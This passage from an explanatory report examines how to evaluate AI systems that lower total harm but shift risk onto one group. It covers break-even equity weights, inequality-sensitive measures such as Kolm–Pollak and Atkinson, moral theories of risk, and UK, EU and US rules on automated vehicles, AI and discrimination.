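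Outsiders seldom have the access needed to run an A/B test. Raman and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit that examined how its chatbot answered users of different backgrounds and required private data that only the company had. They consider such internal work valuable but no substitute for independent evaluation, because a company has its own priorities.

A single deployer may also have too few users from a small group to detect harm to them. With 1,000 members of group B in each arm of an A/B test, it would have about a 15 percent chance of detecting the hypothetical rise. Ten such deployers pooling their results would have about an 80 percent chance, if the model affected their users similarly. The provider is well suited to organize this because it knows who its customers are.

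Some of the people affected never use the product. If an employer's model ranks a job applicant lower because of dialect, the applicant will not appear in any survey of the model's users. To detect this harm, the employer would have to record how applicants from each group fare and compare the results with the decisions its staff would have made.

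## Weighting harm by who bears it

When an evaluator finds a harm shift, someone still has to decide whether the benefit to everyone else outweighs it. In the invented example, the AI system spares group A 360 harms and adds 60 to group B. The net reduction of 300 treats every harm as equally bad, whoever suffers it. An equity weight makes a harm to one group count for more than the same harm to another. With a weight of *w* on B's harms and 1 on A's,

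weighted change in harm = −360 + 60*w*

At a weight of 3, the weighted total falls by 180, and at a weight of 10 it rises by 240. It stays the same at the break-even weight:

break-even weight = harms avoided by everyone else ÷ harms added to the group = 360 ÷ 60 = 6

### Reporting the break-even weight

An evaluator who reports that the break-even weight is 6 lets readers apply their own judgment. Someone who thinks a harm to B is twice as bad as a harm to A will approve of the system, and someone who thinks it is ten times as bad will not. If the evaluator instead picks a weight of 3 and declares the system acceptable, readers who disagree with that weight learn little. The break-even weight also shows how close the decision is. Few people would object to the system at a break-even weight of 500, but at 1.2, giving harm to B even slightly more weight than harm to A would be enough to reject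 it.

Health economists use the same reasoning. *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns* calls a program "win-lose" if it is cost-effective but harms equity, and recommends calculating how much concern for equity it would take to change the decision. The UK government's guide to appraising public spending, *The Green Book* (2026), requires a similar figure called a switching value, which is the value a key variable would have to reach for an option to stop being worth the money. Analysts can also calculate the value at which another option becomes more attractive.

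That second comparison can give a very different answer. Suppose another design would cut A's risk from 10 to 7 per 1,000 and leave B's at 20, for a total of 830 harms. The AI system prevents 90 more harms in A than this design would, but causes 60 more in B, so the break-even weight is only 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. Someone who counts a harm to B twice as much as a harm to A would rank the other design first, the AI system second and the old practice last.

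Uncertainty about the harm to B also makes the break-even weight uncertain. In a trial with 5,000 members of B in each arm, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rise in B's risk would run from about 0.1 to 11.9 per 1,000, or from 1 to 119 added harms. Even if A's gain were known exactly, the break-even weight could be anywhere from 3 to almost 300. And if the evaluator divides people by address and so misses the rise in B's risk, no weight will change the verdict.

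### An equal risk that would be just as bad

Using a fixed weight requires someone to decide which group deserves it. Another approach gives more weight to whoever faces the higher risk. The equally distributed equivalent (EDE) is the level of risk at which a person would be indifferent between everyone facing that level and the actual unequal distribution. *Hundreds of grocery outlets needed across the United States* (2024) describes the EDE in terms of this indifference and uses it to study access to supermarkets.

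One version raises each person's risk to a power *k*, averages the results, and takes the *k*-th root:

EDE = (average of risk^*k*)^(1/*k*)

At *k* = 1 this is the ordinary average. A higher *k* expresses more concern for people at high risk. With the AI system and *k* = 2, the calculation is

√(0.9 × 6² + 0.1 × 26²) = √(32.4 + 67.6) = 10.0

So a reader with this degree of concern would consider the actual distribution, which averages 8 per 1,000, no better than a risk of 10 per 1,000 for everyone.

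The Kolm–Pollak EDE uses exponentials instead of powers, with a parameter κ (kappa) for the degree of concern:

EDE = ln(average of e^(κ × risk)) ÷ κ

*A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) explains it as the average plus a penalty for inequality. Here are both versions for the invented example, with risk measured per 1,000:

| | EDE before | EDE after | Verdict on the AI system |
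|---|---|---|---|
| Power form, *k* = 1 | 11.0 | 8.0 | Better |
| Power form, *k* = 2 | 11.4 | 10.0 | Better |
| Power form, *k* = 3 | 11.9 | 12.5 | Worse |
| Kolm–Pollak, κ = 0.05 | 11.3 | 9.2 | Better |
| Kolm–Pollak, κ = 0.10 | 11.6 | 10.9 | Better |
| Kolm–Pollak, κ = 0.15 | 12.0 | 13.1 | Worse |

The verdict flips near *k* = 2.7 in the power form and near κ = 0.12 in the Kolm–Pollak form. Both flip points are closely related to the break-even weight. If *a* and *b* are the risks in groups A and B, the power form counts one more harm in B (*b* ÷ *a*)^(*k* − 1) times as much as one more in A. At *k* = 2.7, this weight is about 3 at the baseline risks of 10 and 20, and about 12 at the later risks of 6 and 26. Averaged over the whole change, each harm added in B counts 6 times as much as each harm avoided in A.

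The two forms respond differently when everyone's risk changes. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) describes this difference for incomes, but it also applies to risks. The power EDE doubles if everyone's risk doubles, while the Kolm–Pollak EDE rises by 5 per 1,000 if everyone's risk rises by that amount. So multiplying everyone's risk by the same factor never changes how the power form ranks two systems, and adding the same amount to everyone's risk never changes how Kolm–Pollak ranks them.

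This matters when an evaluator decides which risks to include. Suppose everyone in both groups also faces a risk of 20 per 1,000 of the same injury from causes the AI system cannot affect. If the evaluator includes these injuries, A's risk falls from 30 to 26 and B's rises from 40 to 46. The Kolm–Pollak verdict still flips near 0.12, but the power form's flip point moves from 2.7 to about 5.2. An evaluator using the power form with *k* = 3 would therefore reject the system if the background injuries were left out and accept it if they were included, even though the system changes each group's risk by the same amount in both cases.

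Kolm–Pollak is sensitive to units instead. If the evaluator converts risks per 1,000 to percentages, a κ of 0.12 must become 1.2 to keep the same weighting. For this reason, the supermarket study rescales the parameter to fit its data.

When every group becomes safer, the EDE falls at any value of *k* or κ, even if the gains are unequal. For example, the rival system that cuts A's risk to 4 and B's to 12 increases the ratio between the groups' risks but lowers the EDE at *k* = 2 from 11.4 to 5.4. A fall in the EDE does not rule out a harm shift, though, because at *k* = 2 the EDE also falls under the AI system that harms group B.

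### Why income indexes need care with harms

Economists developed EDEs to study income. The best-known version belongs to the Atkinson index, which has an inequality aversion parameter ε (epsilon):

EDE = (average of income^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε))
Atkinson index = 1 − EDE ÷ average income

*Tax Salience* (2026) measures equality by the ratio of the EDE to the average. It proves that this is the only measure that both equals 1 whenever everyone has the same amount and ranks distributions by social welfare when multiplied by the average.

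The formula is the power form with *k* = 1 − ε. When ε is positive, it gives the most weight to the people with the lowest numbers, who are the poorest if the numbers are incomes but the safest if they are harm rates. With ε = 2 and the harm rates from the invented example, the EDE falls from 10.5 to 6.5, or by 38 percent, while the ordinary average falls by 27 percent. At the baseline risks, the formula gives a harm to B a quarter of the weight of a harm to A, so a measure meant to express concern about inequality makes the harm shift look better than an unweighted total does.

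In *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, Sheriff and Maguire (2014) show that the theoretical properties of the Atkinson index and other common indexes make them unsuitable for harms such as pollution. They develop a transformed Atkinson index for harms and recommend the Kolm–Pollak index, which works for both good and bad outcomes.

An analyst might try to avoid the problem by entering the number of people who stay safe, which rises from 990 to 994 per 1,000 in A and falls from 980 to 974 in B. The worse-off group then gets more weight, as it should, but the groups' numbers are so close in proportion that the weights barely differ, and the verdict would not flip until ε reached about 117. With Kolm–Pollak, the analyst only has to reverse the sign of the parameter. The EDE for people who stay safe is then always 1,000 minus the EDE for people who are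 harmed, so both counts give the same verdict.

An inequality index on its own has the same flaw as a risk ratio, since it can rise even when every group becomes safer. Under the rival system, the ratio of the EDE to the average risk at *k* = 2 rises from 1.04 to 1.12, although both groups are much safer.

### Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

Health economists have the most practical experience with these measures. An ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis compares how much health different options would produce for the money, usually in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or a longer period in poorer health. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) also compares who would get that health. Asaria, Griffin and Cookson (2015), in *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, divide it into two stages. Analysts model how health would be distributed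 across social groups under each option, then evaluate those distributions for both total health and unfair inequality.

One example is the NHS bowel cancer screening program. A fixed budget could pay for a reminder sent to everyone or one targeted at people with the lowest incomes. The universal reminder was better value if only average QALYs counted, but the targeted one reduced inequality. According to *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, the targeted reminder became the better choice once the Atkinson parameter passed 8 or the Kolm parameter passed 0.12. A survey of the English public produced values of 10.95 and 0.15, so by those values the health service should have chosen the targeted reminder.

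That was a choice between two ways of distributing a benefit. DCEA can also reveal a harm shift, because it counts the health that people lose when a new technology takes money from other care. Suppose a hospital system buys an invented AI tool that produces 1,000 QALYs, 150 of them for patients in the most deprived fifth of neighborhoods. To pay for it, managers cut other services that would have produced 800 QALYs. The result for the most deprived fifth depends on how much of that loss they bear:

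| Share of the lost care borne by the most deprived fifth | QALYs gained | QALYs lost | Net for the most deprived fifth | Net for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 160 | −10 | +200 |
| 22% | 150 | 176 | −26 | +200 |
| 24% | 150 | 192 | −42 | +200 |

The three shares are the scenarios in the *Support document* on health inequalities from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for new treatments. In every row, total health rises but the most deprived fifth loses health. An evaluator who checked only the tool's diagnostic accuracy would not find this loss.

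### How much weight the public gives

Most people surveyed would give up some total health for a more equal distribution, according to a review that *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* cites. How much they would give up is much less clear.

According to *An eye on equity*, a DCEA of an eye drug, the English value of 10.95 means that health gains for the most deprived fifth count seven times as much as gains for the least deprived fifth. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, the median Atkinson parameter among 440 respondents was 9.1, which gives the poorest fifth a weight of 7.2 relative to the richest. The Kolm parameter gives a weight of 6.4. The confidence interval for the Atkinson parameter, 4.5 to 9.7, corresponds to weights of about 2.7 to 8.2.

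Analysts often use much lower values. *The Conventional Cost-Effectiveness and Distributional Cost-Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* notes that the United States has no established parameter and that earlier literature suggests 0.5 to 3.0. *Medicaid Expansion Among Nonelderly Adults and Cardiovascular Disease* uses 0.5, which it calls conservative. Given the health gap between rich and poor in the American survey, a parameter of 0.5 implies a weight of 1.1, and 3.0 implies 1.9. For group B, a weight of 1.1 would favor the AI system, while 7.2 would count against it.

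The same parameter can also produce very different weights depending on how researchers measure health. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* reports that an Atkinson parameter of 10 gives the most deprived group a weight of 4.79 if health is scored on a continuous scale, and 21.69 if people are counted as either in good health or not. AI evaluations often record harm as yes or no, so the same problem can affect them.

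An evaluator should therefore never copy a parameter from one study into another. The English value of 10.95 makes a harm to B count only 1.1 to 1.25 times as much as a harm to A when it is applied to the numbers who stay safe in the invented example. If it is entered as *k* in the power form, it makes a harm to B count almost 1,000 times as much at the baseline risks. The Kolm flip point is 0.12 in both the screening study and the invented example, but this is a coincidence, because the first applies to QALYs and the second to harms per 1,000 people.

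A survey about risk is more relevant to AI systems that prevent or cause injuries. In *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, American respondents considered health risks from environmental causes. The average respondent would accept a 22 percent higher average risk if everyone faced the same risk, but only a 5 percent lower average income if everyone had the same income. This suggests that weights derived from attitudes to income could understate concern about unequal risks. The 22 percent figure applies to the risk distribution in the survey, and people might accept a larger increase to avoid a more unequal distribution.

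### Official guidance in Britain and the United States

NICE updated its methods in May 2025 to explain how companies can submit DCEA evidence. In its support document, NICE tells them to show gains, losses and net benefit for each fifth of the population, ranked by neighborhood deprivation, but not to apply inequality aversion weights to QALYs. Committees judge the distribution themselves, and if they consider the effect on inequality substantial, they can be more flexible about the price they will accept.

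NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its July board meeting, identified only two cases so far in which a committee had considered such evidence under the new rules, both for cancer drugs. One committee accepted that pembrolizumab could reduce health inequalities in cervical cancer, despite several weaknesses in the analysis. The other concluded that zanidatamab, for bile duct cancer, would have a negligible effect on them. NICE expected few submissions because the analyses need a lot of data and it intends them for exceptional cases.

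The Green Book does allow weights, but bases them on income:

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

Both incomes are adjusted for household size. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2^1.3 = 2.5. A group would need an income of about a quarter of the national median to reach the break-even weight of 6 in the invented example. The formula applies to changes in income, so it could help weigh fraud victims' losses but does not directly apply to injuries. Analysts must show the unweighted results next to the weighted ones.

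American policy has changed direction twice since 2023. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guidance on how federal agencies should analyze regulations. The November 2023 version suggested weighting costs and benefits by income, with an exponent of 1.4 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). A household with a third of the median income would get a weight of 3^1.4, or about 4.7. Agencies still had to publish conventional estimates, and the circular exempted risks of death from the weights.

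In early 2025, an executive order (govinfo, 2025) directed the budget office to revoke the new circular and reinstate the 2003 version. Febrizio and colleagues report that the office did so that February. The 2003 circular asks agencies to describe separately how costs and benefits fall on different groups. According to Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines*, agencies have rarely followed this instruction in any meaningful way.

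Weights were rare even before the reversal. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (2026) examined 907 official analyses from the United States, Britain and the European Union, dating from 2016 to 2020. Five used distributional weights, all of them British and mostly about income transfers. Only three of the 907 calculated the net benefit for any subgroup, which an evaluator needs to know before weights are useful.

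### Few uses in AI evaluation

Equity weights and EDEs also seem rare in published evaluations of AI systems. Researchers have used them to study drugs, cancer screening, pollution and the location of shops. *Efficiency and equity of community-based falls prevention pathways*, for example, ranks ways of preventing falls among older people by EDE, using both the Atkinson and Kolm versions at several levels of inequality aversion.

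Someone evaluating an AI system could do the same with little extra work, since the calculation needs only each group's size and its risk with and without the system, but those figures are hard to obtain. Suppose an evaluator knows only that a new chatbot model refuses more requests from one group. To calculate a break-even weight, they would also need an estimate of how many of those refusals cause harm, and how serious that harm is compared with the harm from the answers the model now avoids.

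### Arbitrary weights, hidden losses and double counting

Critics object that no evidence can establish the right weight. Cordes (2026) argues in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the case for income weights rests more on what seems reasonable than on data, and would leave the weighting to decision-makers and the political process. The wide range of published parameters supports this criticism.

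Declining to use weights is also a choice. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) points out that a dollar is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so analysts who add up unweighted dollars understate effects on the poor. This is a good argument for weighting fraud losses, but a weaker one for weighting injury counts, which already treat an injury to a poor person as equal to one to a rich person. For injuries, the break-even weight is easier to defend than any particular weight because the evaluator doesn't have to choose a weight.

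Another objection is that a weighted total, like an unweighted one, does not show who loses. With a weight of 3 on B's harms, the AI system scores 540 + 3 × 260 = 1,320. A system that cut A's risk to 8 per 1,000 and left B's at 20 would get the same score, 720 + 3 × 200 = 1,320. Only the AI system raises B's risk. Cordes wants agencies to present efficiency and distribution separately for this reason, and Blomquist would use weighted figures only as a supplement. An evaluator who publishes a weighted total or an EDE should put each group's change in risk beside it.

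Double counting is the easiest of these problems to overlook. Suppose members of group B take longer to recover, so the evaluator scores each of their harms as 1.5 times as severe. The 60 added harms then count as 90, and the break-even weight falls from 6 to 360 ÷ 90 = 4. A reader who also gives B a higher weight partly because its members recover slowly would count that disadvantage twice.

An equity weight on B's harms double counts only if the reason for the weight is already in the figures. B's higher risk alone does not make it double counting, because risk determines how many harms occur and the weight expresses how much each one matters. An EDE, however, already gives B extra weight because its risk is higher. At *k* = 2 and the baseline risks, one more harm in B counts twice as much as one in A. If an evaluator also multiplied B's harms by an equity weight of 3 because the group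 is at high risk, each would count six times as much as one in A.

To prevent this, the evaluator can list the reasons for the weight and check whether the estimate of harm already accounts for each one. If B's low income means an injury leads to debt, and the evaluator counted only the injury, a weight can represent the omitted debt. If the severity score already includes the debt, low income justifies a further weight only for someone who believes that harm to people who are already badly off matters more in itself.

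## When net benefit justifies added risk to a group

Judging a harm shift by its break-even weight assumes that group B's loss can be weighed against group A's gain. Some moral theories allow this, but others hold that no gain to A can justify making B worse off.

### Five positions on the same choice

Suppose a hospital in the invented example can keep the old practice, adopt the AI system, or choose the cautious alternative design, which cuts A's risk only to 7 per 1,000 but leaves B's at 20. The old practice would result in 1,100 harms, the AI system in 800, and the cautious design in 830.

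Someone who wants to minimize total harm chooses the AI system. They assume that equally severe harms are equally bad whoever suffers them, that harms can be added up, and that the right choice is the one with the smallest sum. Critics mostly object to adding up harms across people. A person may sensibly accept a small loss for a larger gain, but here the loss and the gain go to different people. Defenders reply that the members of A are separate people too, and that keeping the old practice protects 60 people in B but allows 360 more injuries in A.

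Under the compensation test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. If everyone values avoiding one harm at $10,000, group A gains $3.6 million and group B loses $600,000. A's members could pay every member of B $60 by contributing $6.67 each, so the AI system passes. But the test does not require anyone to pay, so B can be left worse off. The result also depends on how analysts value the harm. If B's members are poor and could afford only $2,000 to avoid it, the same injuries count as a loss of only $120,000.

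Prioritarians give extra moral weight to benefits and losses for people who are badly off. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends this view in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). Whether a prioritarian accepts the AI system depends on how much extra weight B's members receive, and on whether the weights apply to people's risks beforehand or to how their lives turn out. Adler applies them to how lives turn out. If an injured member of A ends up as badly off as an injured member of B, their injuries get equal weight and the AI system is preferable, as it is for someone minimizing total harm. B's injuries count for more only if its members are worse off in other ways, such as being poor or chronically ill.

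A fourth position allows no group to be worse off than at its baseline. It assumes that each group has a claim against added risk that benefits to others cannot cancel. The hospital must then reject the AI system and may choose the cautious design, which results in 30 more harms in total than the AI system. But the rule protects whichever arrangement came first. If a second hospital already used the AI system, returning to the old practice would raise A's risk from 6 to 10, so the rule would forbid that as well. Defenders have to argue that imposing a new risk is worse than failing to remove an old one.

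Under the last position, the test is whether each person could accept the risk. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something overrides it. An absolute right would prohibit ordinary life. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that most people think it wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of hitting a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. Hansson holds that the right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

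The AI system alone offers B's members no advantage. But suppose the hospital also runs a program that cuts B's risk of an equally serious injury by 10 per 1,000 and raises A's by 1. Each alone shifts harm from one group to the other, but together they lower A's risk by 3 per 1,000 and B's by 4. The arrangement could then meet Hansson's condition if it is also equitable. However, this reasoning would let a hospital defend almost any harm to B by pointing to an unrelated benefit. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder observes that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have so far produced only philosophical sketches.

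### Before or after the outcome is known

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and they compare individual complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues for judging these complaints by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Under the AI system, each member of B can complain of a risk 6 per 1,000 higher than before. Under the old practice, each member of A can complain of missing a reduction of 4 per 1,000. Each member of B has the larger complaint, so the comparison favors the old practice, even though A has nine times as many members. If B's risk had risen by only 3 per 1,000, the comparison would favor the AI system, but the system would still violate the rule against making any group worse off.

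Judging after the outcome gives a different answer. The injured are then the ones with complaints, and their injuries are equally severe under either option. Comparing them one to one produces a tie, and if numbers break ties, the AI system is the better option, with 800 people injured instead of 1,100. Frick uses vaccination to argue against waiting for the outcome. A vaccine can greatly improve every child's prospects and still be almost certain to fail a few of them, so a rule that considered only the worst individual result could reject it.

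| Position | AI system or old practice? | AI system or cautious design? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize total harm | AI system | AI system |
| Winners could compensate losers, equal valuations | AI system | AI system |
| Priority to the worse off | AI system if B's weight is below 6 | AI system if B's weight is below 1.5 |
| No group worse off | Old practice | Cautious design |
| Largest individual complaint, judged beforehand | Old practice | Cautious design |

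### Does some group always lose?

The hardest objection to the no-group-worse-off rule is that if people are divided finely enough, some group will almost always lose. Suppose a system lowers risk by 3 per 1,000 on average, and its true effect varies between groups with a standard deviation of 3. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of groups are worse off. With 10 independent groups, the chance that at least one loses is 82 percent, and with 20 it is 97 percent. A system that lowers risk by 9 per 1,000 on average, with the same spread, would still have a 13 percent chance of harming at least one of 100 groups and a 74 percent chance of harming at least one of 1,000 groups.

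These would be real increases in risk, not false alarms from small samples. If each person counted as a group, the rule would prohibit seat belts, which occasionally injure someone who would otherwise have been unhurt. Frick's approach faces a similar problem, because the more an evaluator knows about each person, the more an assessment made before the outcome resembles one made after it.

One reply is to fix the groups in advance and apply the rule only to them. Pedestrians, children and disabled people are plausible choices because they are easily injured or have long had little say in road design. This keeps the number of groups small but leaves some people unprotected. If a car fails to recognize a construction worker in yellow, the rule protects that worker only if construction workers are on the list. The choice of groups also needs a moral defense, since a company could choose groups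 broad enough to conceal the people it harms.

Another option is to tolerate a small rise in risk. With a margin of 1 per 1,000, group B could suffer up to 10 added harms and the system would still pass. A margin can allow for imprecise measurement or reflect a judgment that a small added risk is morally acceptable, and regulators should say which they mean. If they mean the second, they accept that a benefit to others can justify some harm to B, and the dispute is then about how much. A percentage margin also gives the larger allowance to the group already in more danger. Five percent of the baseline is 1 per 1,000 for B but only 0.5 for A.

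A third reply is to prohibit only avoidable losses. Koopman and Widen expect some people to object when a pattern of losses continues that a manufacturer could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm falls. Under this rule, the invented AI system fails only because the cautious design exists. B's protection therefore depends on what engineers can build and how much others will give up. Choosing the cautious design avoids 60 harms in B but means not preventing 90 in A, and people may disagree about whether that is reasonable. A developer also has little reason to look for an alternative that would force it to change its product, so it should have to show that it searched.

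Together, these replies answer the objection by changing the rule from a ban on raising a listed group's risk to a strong presumption against it. The presumption is easier to defend, but someone who adopts all three replies can no longer claim that B's loss can never be traded for A's gain.

### Four rules for automated vehicles

Governments and their advisers have had to choose between these positions for driverless cars. In the invented example, group A could be car occupants and group B pedestrians.

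Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) said licensing automated driving is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving. The commission asked designers to minimize the risk to vulnerable road users, but did not set a baseline for each group. The invented system would pass the test of total harm. The commission also prohibited "offsetting" victims against one another in unavoidable accidents, and wrote that people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. That principle seems to favor the pedestrians, but it concerns how a car behaves in an emergency, not whether a government should license it.

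The commission's explanation comes closer to a rule about groups. It held that programming cars to minimize the number of victims could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Its reasoning resembles Frick's and includes the same comparison with vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be hit, such programming is in everyone's interest, including that of the eventual victims. The argument fails for group B, whose members face more risk from the start. Read literally, "in equal measure" would also rule out programming that lowers everyone's risk by different amounts, although the appeal to everyone's interest requires only that everyone's risk fall.

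The European Commission's expert group went further in its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. It opposed letting the risk to any category of road user rise above a benchmark based on conventional driving. The test applies to each new model or update, so a company could not offset a dangerous release with the good record of its other cars. It also could not offset injuries with benefits such as less congestion. The group would let cars give cyclists extra room, even if this leaves less for other road users, as long as total harm to those other users does not rise above its current level.

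In Britain, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposed that the transport secretary publish a safety standard. Pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and horse riders had told the commissions that existing road users should not face greater risks than they do now. The commissions expected the standard to reflect this, and suggested measures to check that disabled road users are no worse off. In their overview, they state more firmly that the standard should require no greater risk to identifiable groups. But their formal recommendation calls only for a comparison with harm caused by human drivers in Great Britain.

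Parliament then passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety better than it would otherwise be. Neither aim refers to groups of road users, but the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, includes ten draft principles, the sixth of which is that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

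| | Test for total harm | Test for each group | Invented AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| German code, 2017 | Less than with human driving | No baseline for each group | Passes the test for total harm |
| European expert report, 2020 | No more than the benchmark | No category at greater risk | Fails |
| Law Commissions, 2022 | Fewer deaths and injuries than with human drivers | No greater risk to identifiable groups | Fails |
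| British draft, 2026 | Better road safety overall | No "disproportionate" increase | Depends on the definition |

### How much is "disproportionate"?

A regulator can enforce a ban on any increase in a group's risk by comparing that risk with its baseline. To judge whether an increase is disproportionate, the regulator must also decide what it should be proportionate to. The draft does not define "disproportionate", which can be read in at least three ways.

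| Increase compared with | Figure for group B | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| B's own baseline | 30 percent higher | Depends on the limit |
| The benefit to everyone else | 60 harms added, 360 avoided | Could pass |
| B's share of the population | 10 percent of people, all of the added harm | Fails |

If regulators compared the increase in group B's risk with the benefit to others, they would weigh B's loss against group A's gain, which a ban on any increase rules out. If they compared it with B's share of the population, almost any harm shift would fail the test, because the losing group bears all the added harm. Regulators could also read the wording as a tolerance margin, which would allow small increases and let them set the limit.

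The Department for Transport is stricter in its commentary than in its draft. It writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group's safety. In its summary of responses to an earlier call for evidence, the department reports that 85 percent of the 59 people and organizations who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Several asked for incident data separated by type of road user, which is needed to apply any of these readings.

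Even strict wording would not be an absolute ban. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles when authorizing a vehicle, which leaves room for judgment. The draft also sets no numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to tell whether they have met one.

The UK's safety principles for automated vehicles are still in draft. The consultation closed on September 9, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The next day, the industry body ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). In the ministerial statement *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government would submit the final principles for approval in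 2027. Until then, the government could still define "disproportionate" or drop the word.

### AI law and discrimination law

Outside driving, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a search for harm shifts. Article 27 requires certain organizations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk AI system. The rule covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The assessment must state which groups are likely to be affected, what specific harms they may suffer, and what the organization will do if those harms occur. A public hospital that uses AI to rank emergency patients would need such an assessment.

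The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed the start of this duty from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Organizations will then have to describe risks to groups but not measure each group's baseline, and the article does not prohibit a harm shift. An evaluator could still use the assessment to record the groups and their baselines before deployment.

American law has no general equivalent, but some civil rights statutes prohibit unjustified disparate impact, a disproportionate effect on a protected group, even when no one intended to discriminate. In employment cases, the worker must first show the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt, a step that resembles the rule against avoidable losses.

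In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for recipients of federal funds. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under federal employment law. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 bring a nationwide collective claim against Workday over its hiring software. People who relied on agencies to act for them have lost more protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot bring disparate-impact suits under the civil rights law that covers federally funded programs.

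Disparate-impact law is also a poor match for harm shifts, because it compares groups with each other instead of with their own baselines and covers only certain activities and traits. Group B's members have low incomes and chronic illnesses. Many chronic illnesses count as disabilities under federal law, but a low income is not a protected trait.

### Responding to a detected shift

The best response to a detected harm shift is usually to redesign the system, since this can preserve A's gain without harming B, which would cut total harm to 740. That result is better than the original system under every position above. But a redesign takes time and may fail, as it did when Waymo's vehicles committed school-bus violations after a software fix, so the evaluator has to measure B's risk again afterward.

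Restricting deployment can immediately limit harms to the same 740. The hospital would use the AI system for A and keep the old practice for B. This works only if staff can tell who belongs to B and if B's added harm comes from using the system on B. Pedestrians cannot opt out of the cars around them, and moving A's patients up a shared queue would still make B's patients wait longer. In these cases, an authority can restrict where and when the system runs.

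The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the national government can grant permits for driverless passenger services only with the consent of the city's transport authority. The committee was not convinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex roads. It also objected that the vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible and that operators planned to run them without a driver to help older and disabled passengers. A driverless service could therefore reduce injuries but leave some disabled people with worse transport if it displaced accessible taxis.

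Compensation does not prevent the added injuries. It is also unclear whom to pay, because nobody can tell which of the 260 injured members of B would have been safe under the old practice. At $10,000 per injury, compensating all 260 would cost $2.6 million, while the added harm is worth $600,000. Paying every member of B $60 would match the added harm, but would give an injured person far too little. British law requires insurers to compensate people injured by a self-driving vehicle without proof that anyone was at fault. This makes payment more reliable, but it does not help people who face a higher risk and have not yet been injured, and compensation is a poor remedy for deaths.

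Consent is more promising in medicine than on the road. A hospital could tell members of B that their risk is 26 per 1,000 with the AI system and 20 without it, and let them choose. Most would presumably decline unless the system offered them something else, such as a faster appointment, so the result would be close to restricted deployment. The choice is not free if refusing the system means giving up care. Other road users cannot consent individually. The European expert group recommends public deliberation that includes them, which can make a decision more legitimate but does not amount to individual consent.

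If none of these responses is feasible, a decision-maker who thinks the benefit is large enough can accept the shift and monitor it. The British commissions argue that a regulator should not ignore an incident merely because overall harm is within the accepted limit. The regulator could require improvements, but should not withdraw a vehicle's authorization unless similar incidents seem likely to push harm above the limit.

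Accepting a shift is safer with a stopping rule set in advance. Suppose the counts in the invented example are annual and the hospital agrees to pause the system if B suffers more than 290 harms in a year. If B's risk stays at 26 per 1,000, chance alone would trigger a pause in about 3 percent of years. If the risk rises to 32 per 1,000, a pause within a year would be about 95 percent likely. The rule would offer little protection against a smaller rise, such as to 28, and none against the 60 harms already accepted.

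### When waiting causes harm

Each year that the hospital keeps the old practice instead of the AI system, 300 more harms occur overall. Delay therefore harms people too, although nobody can identify them in advance. The British commissions describe the argument that even a slightly safer vehicle saves lives and can save more as it improves. The Department for Transport similarly argues against requiring more than careful and competent driving, because a higher standard would probably delay deployment and its safety benefits.

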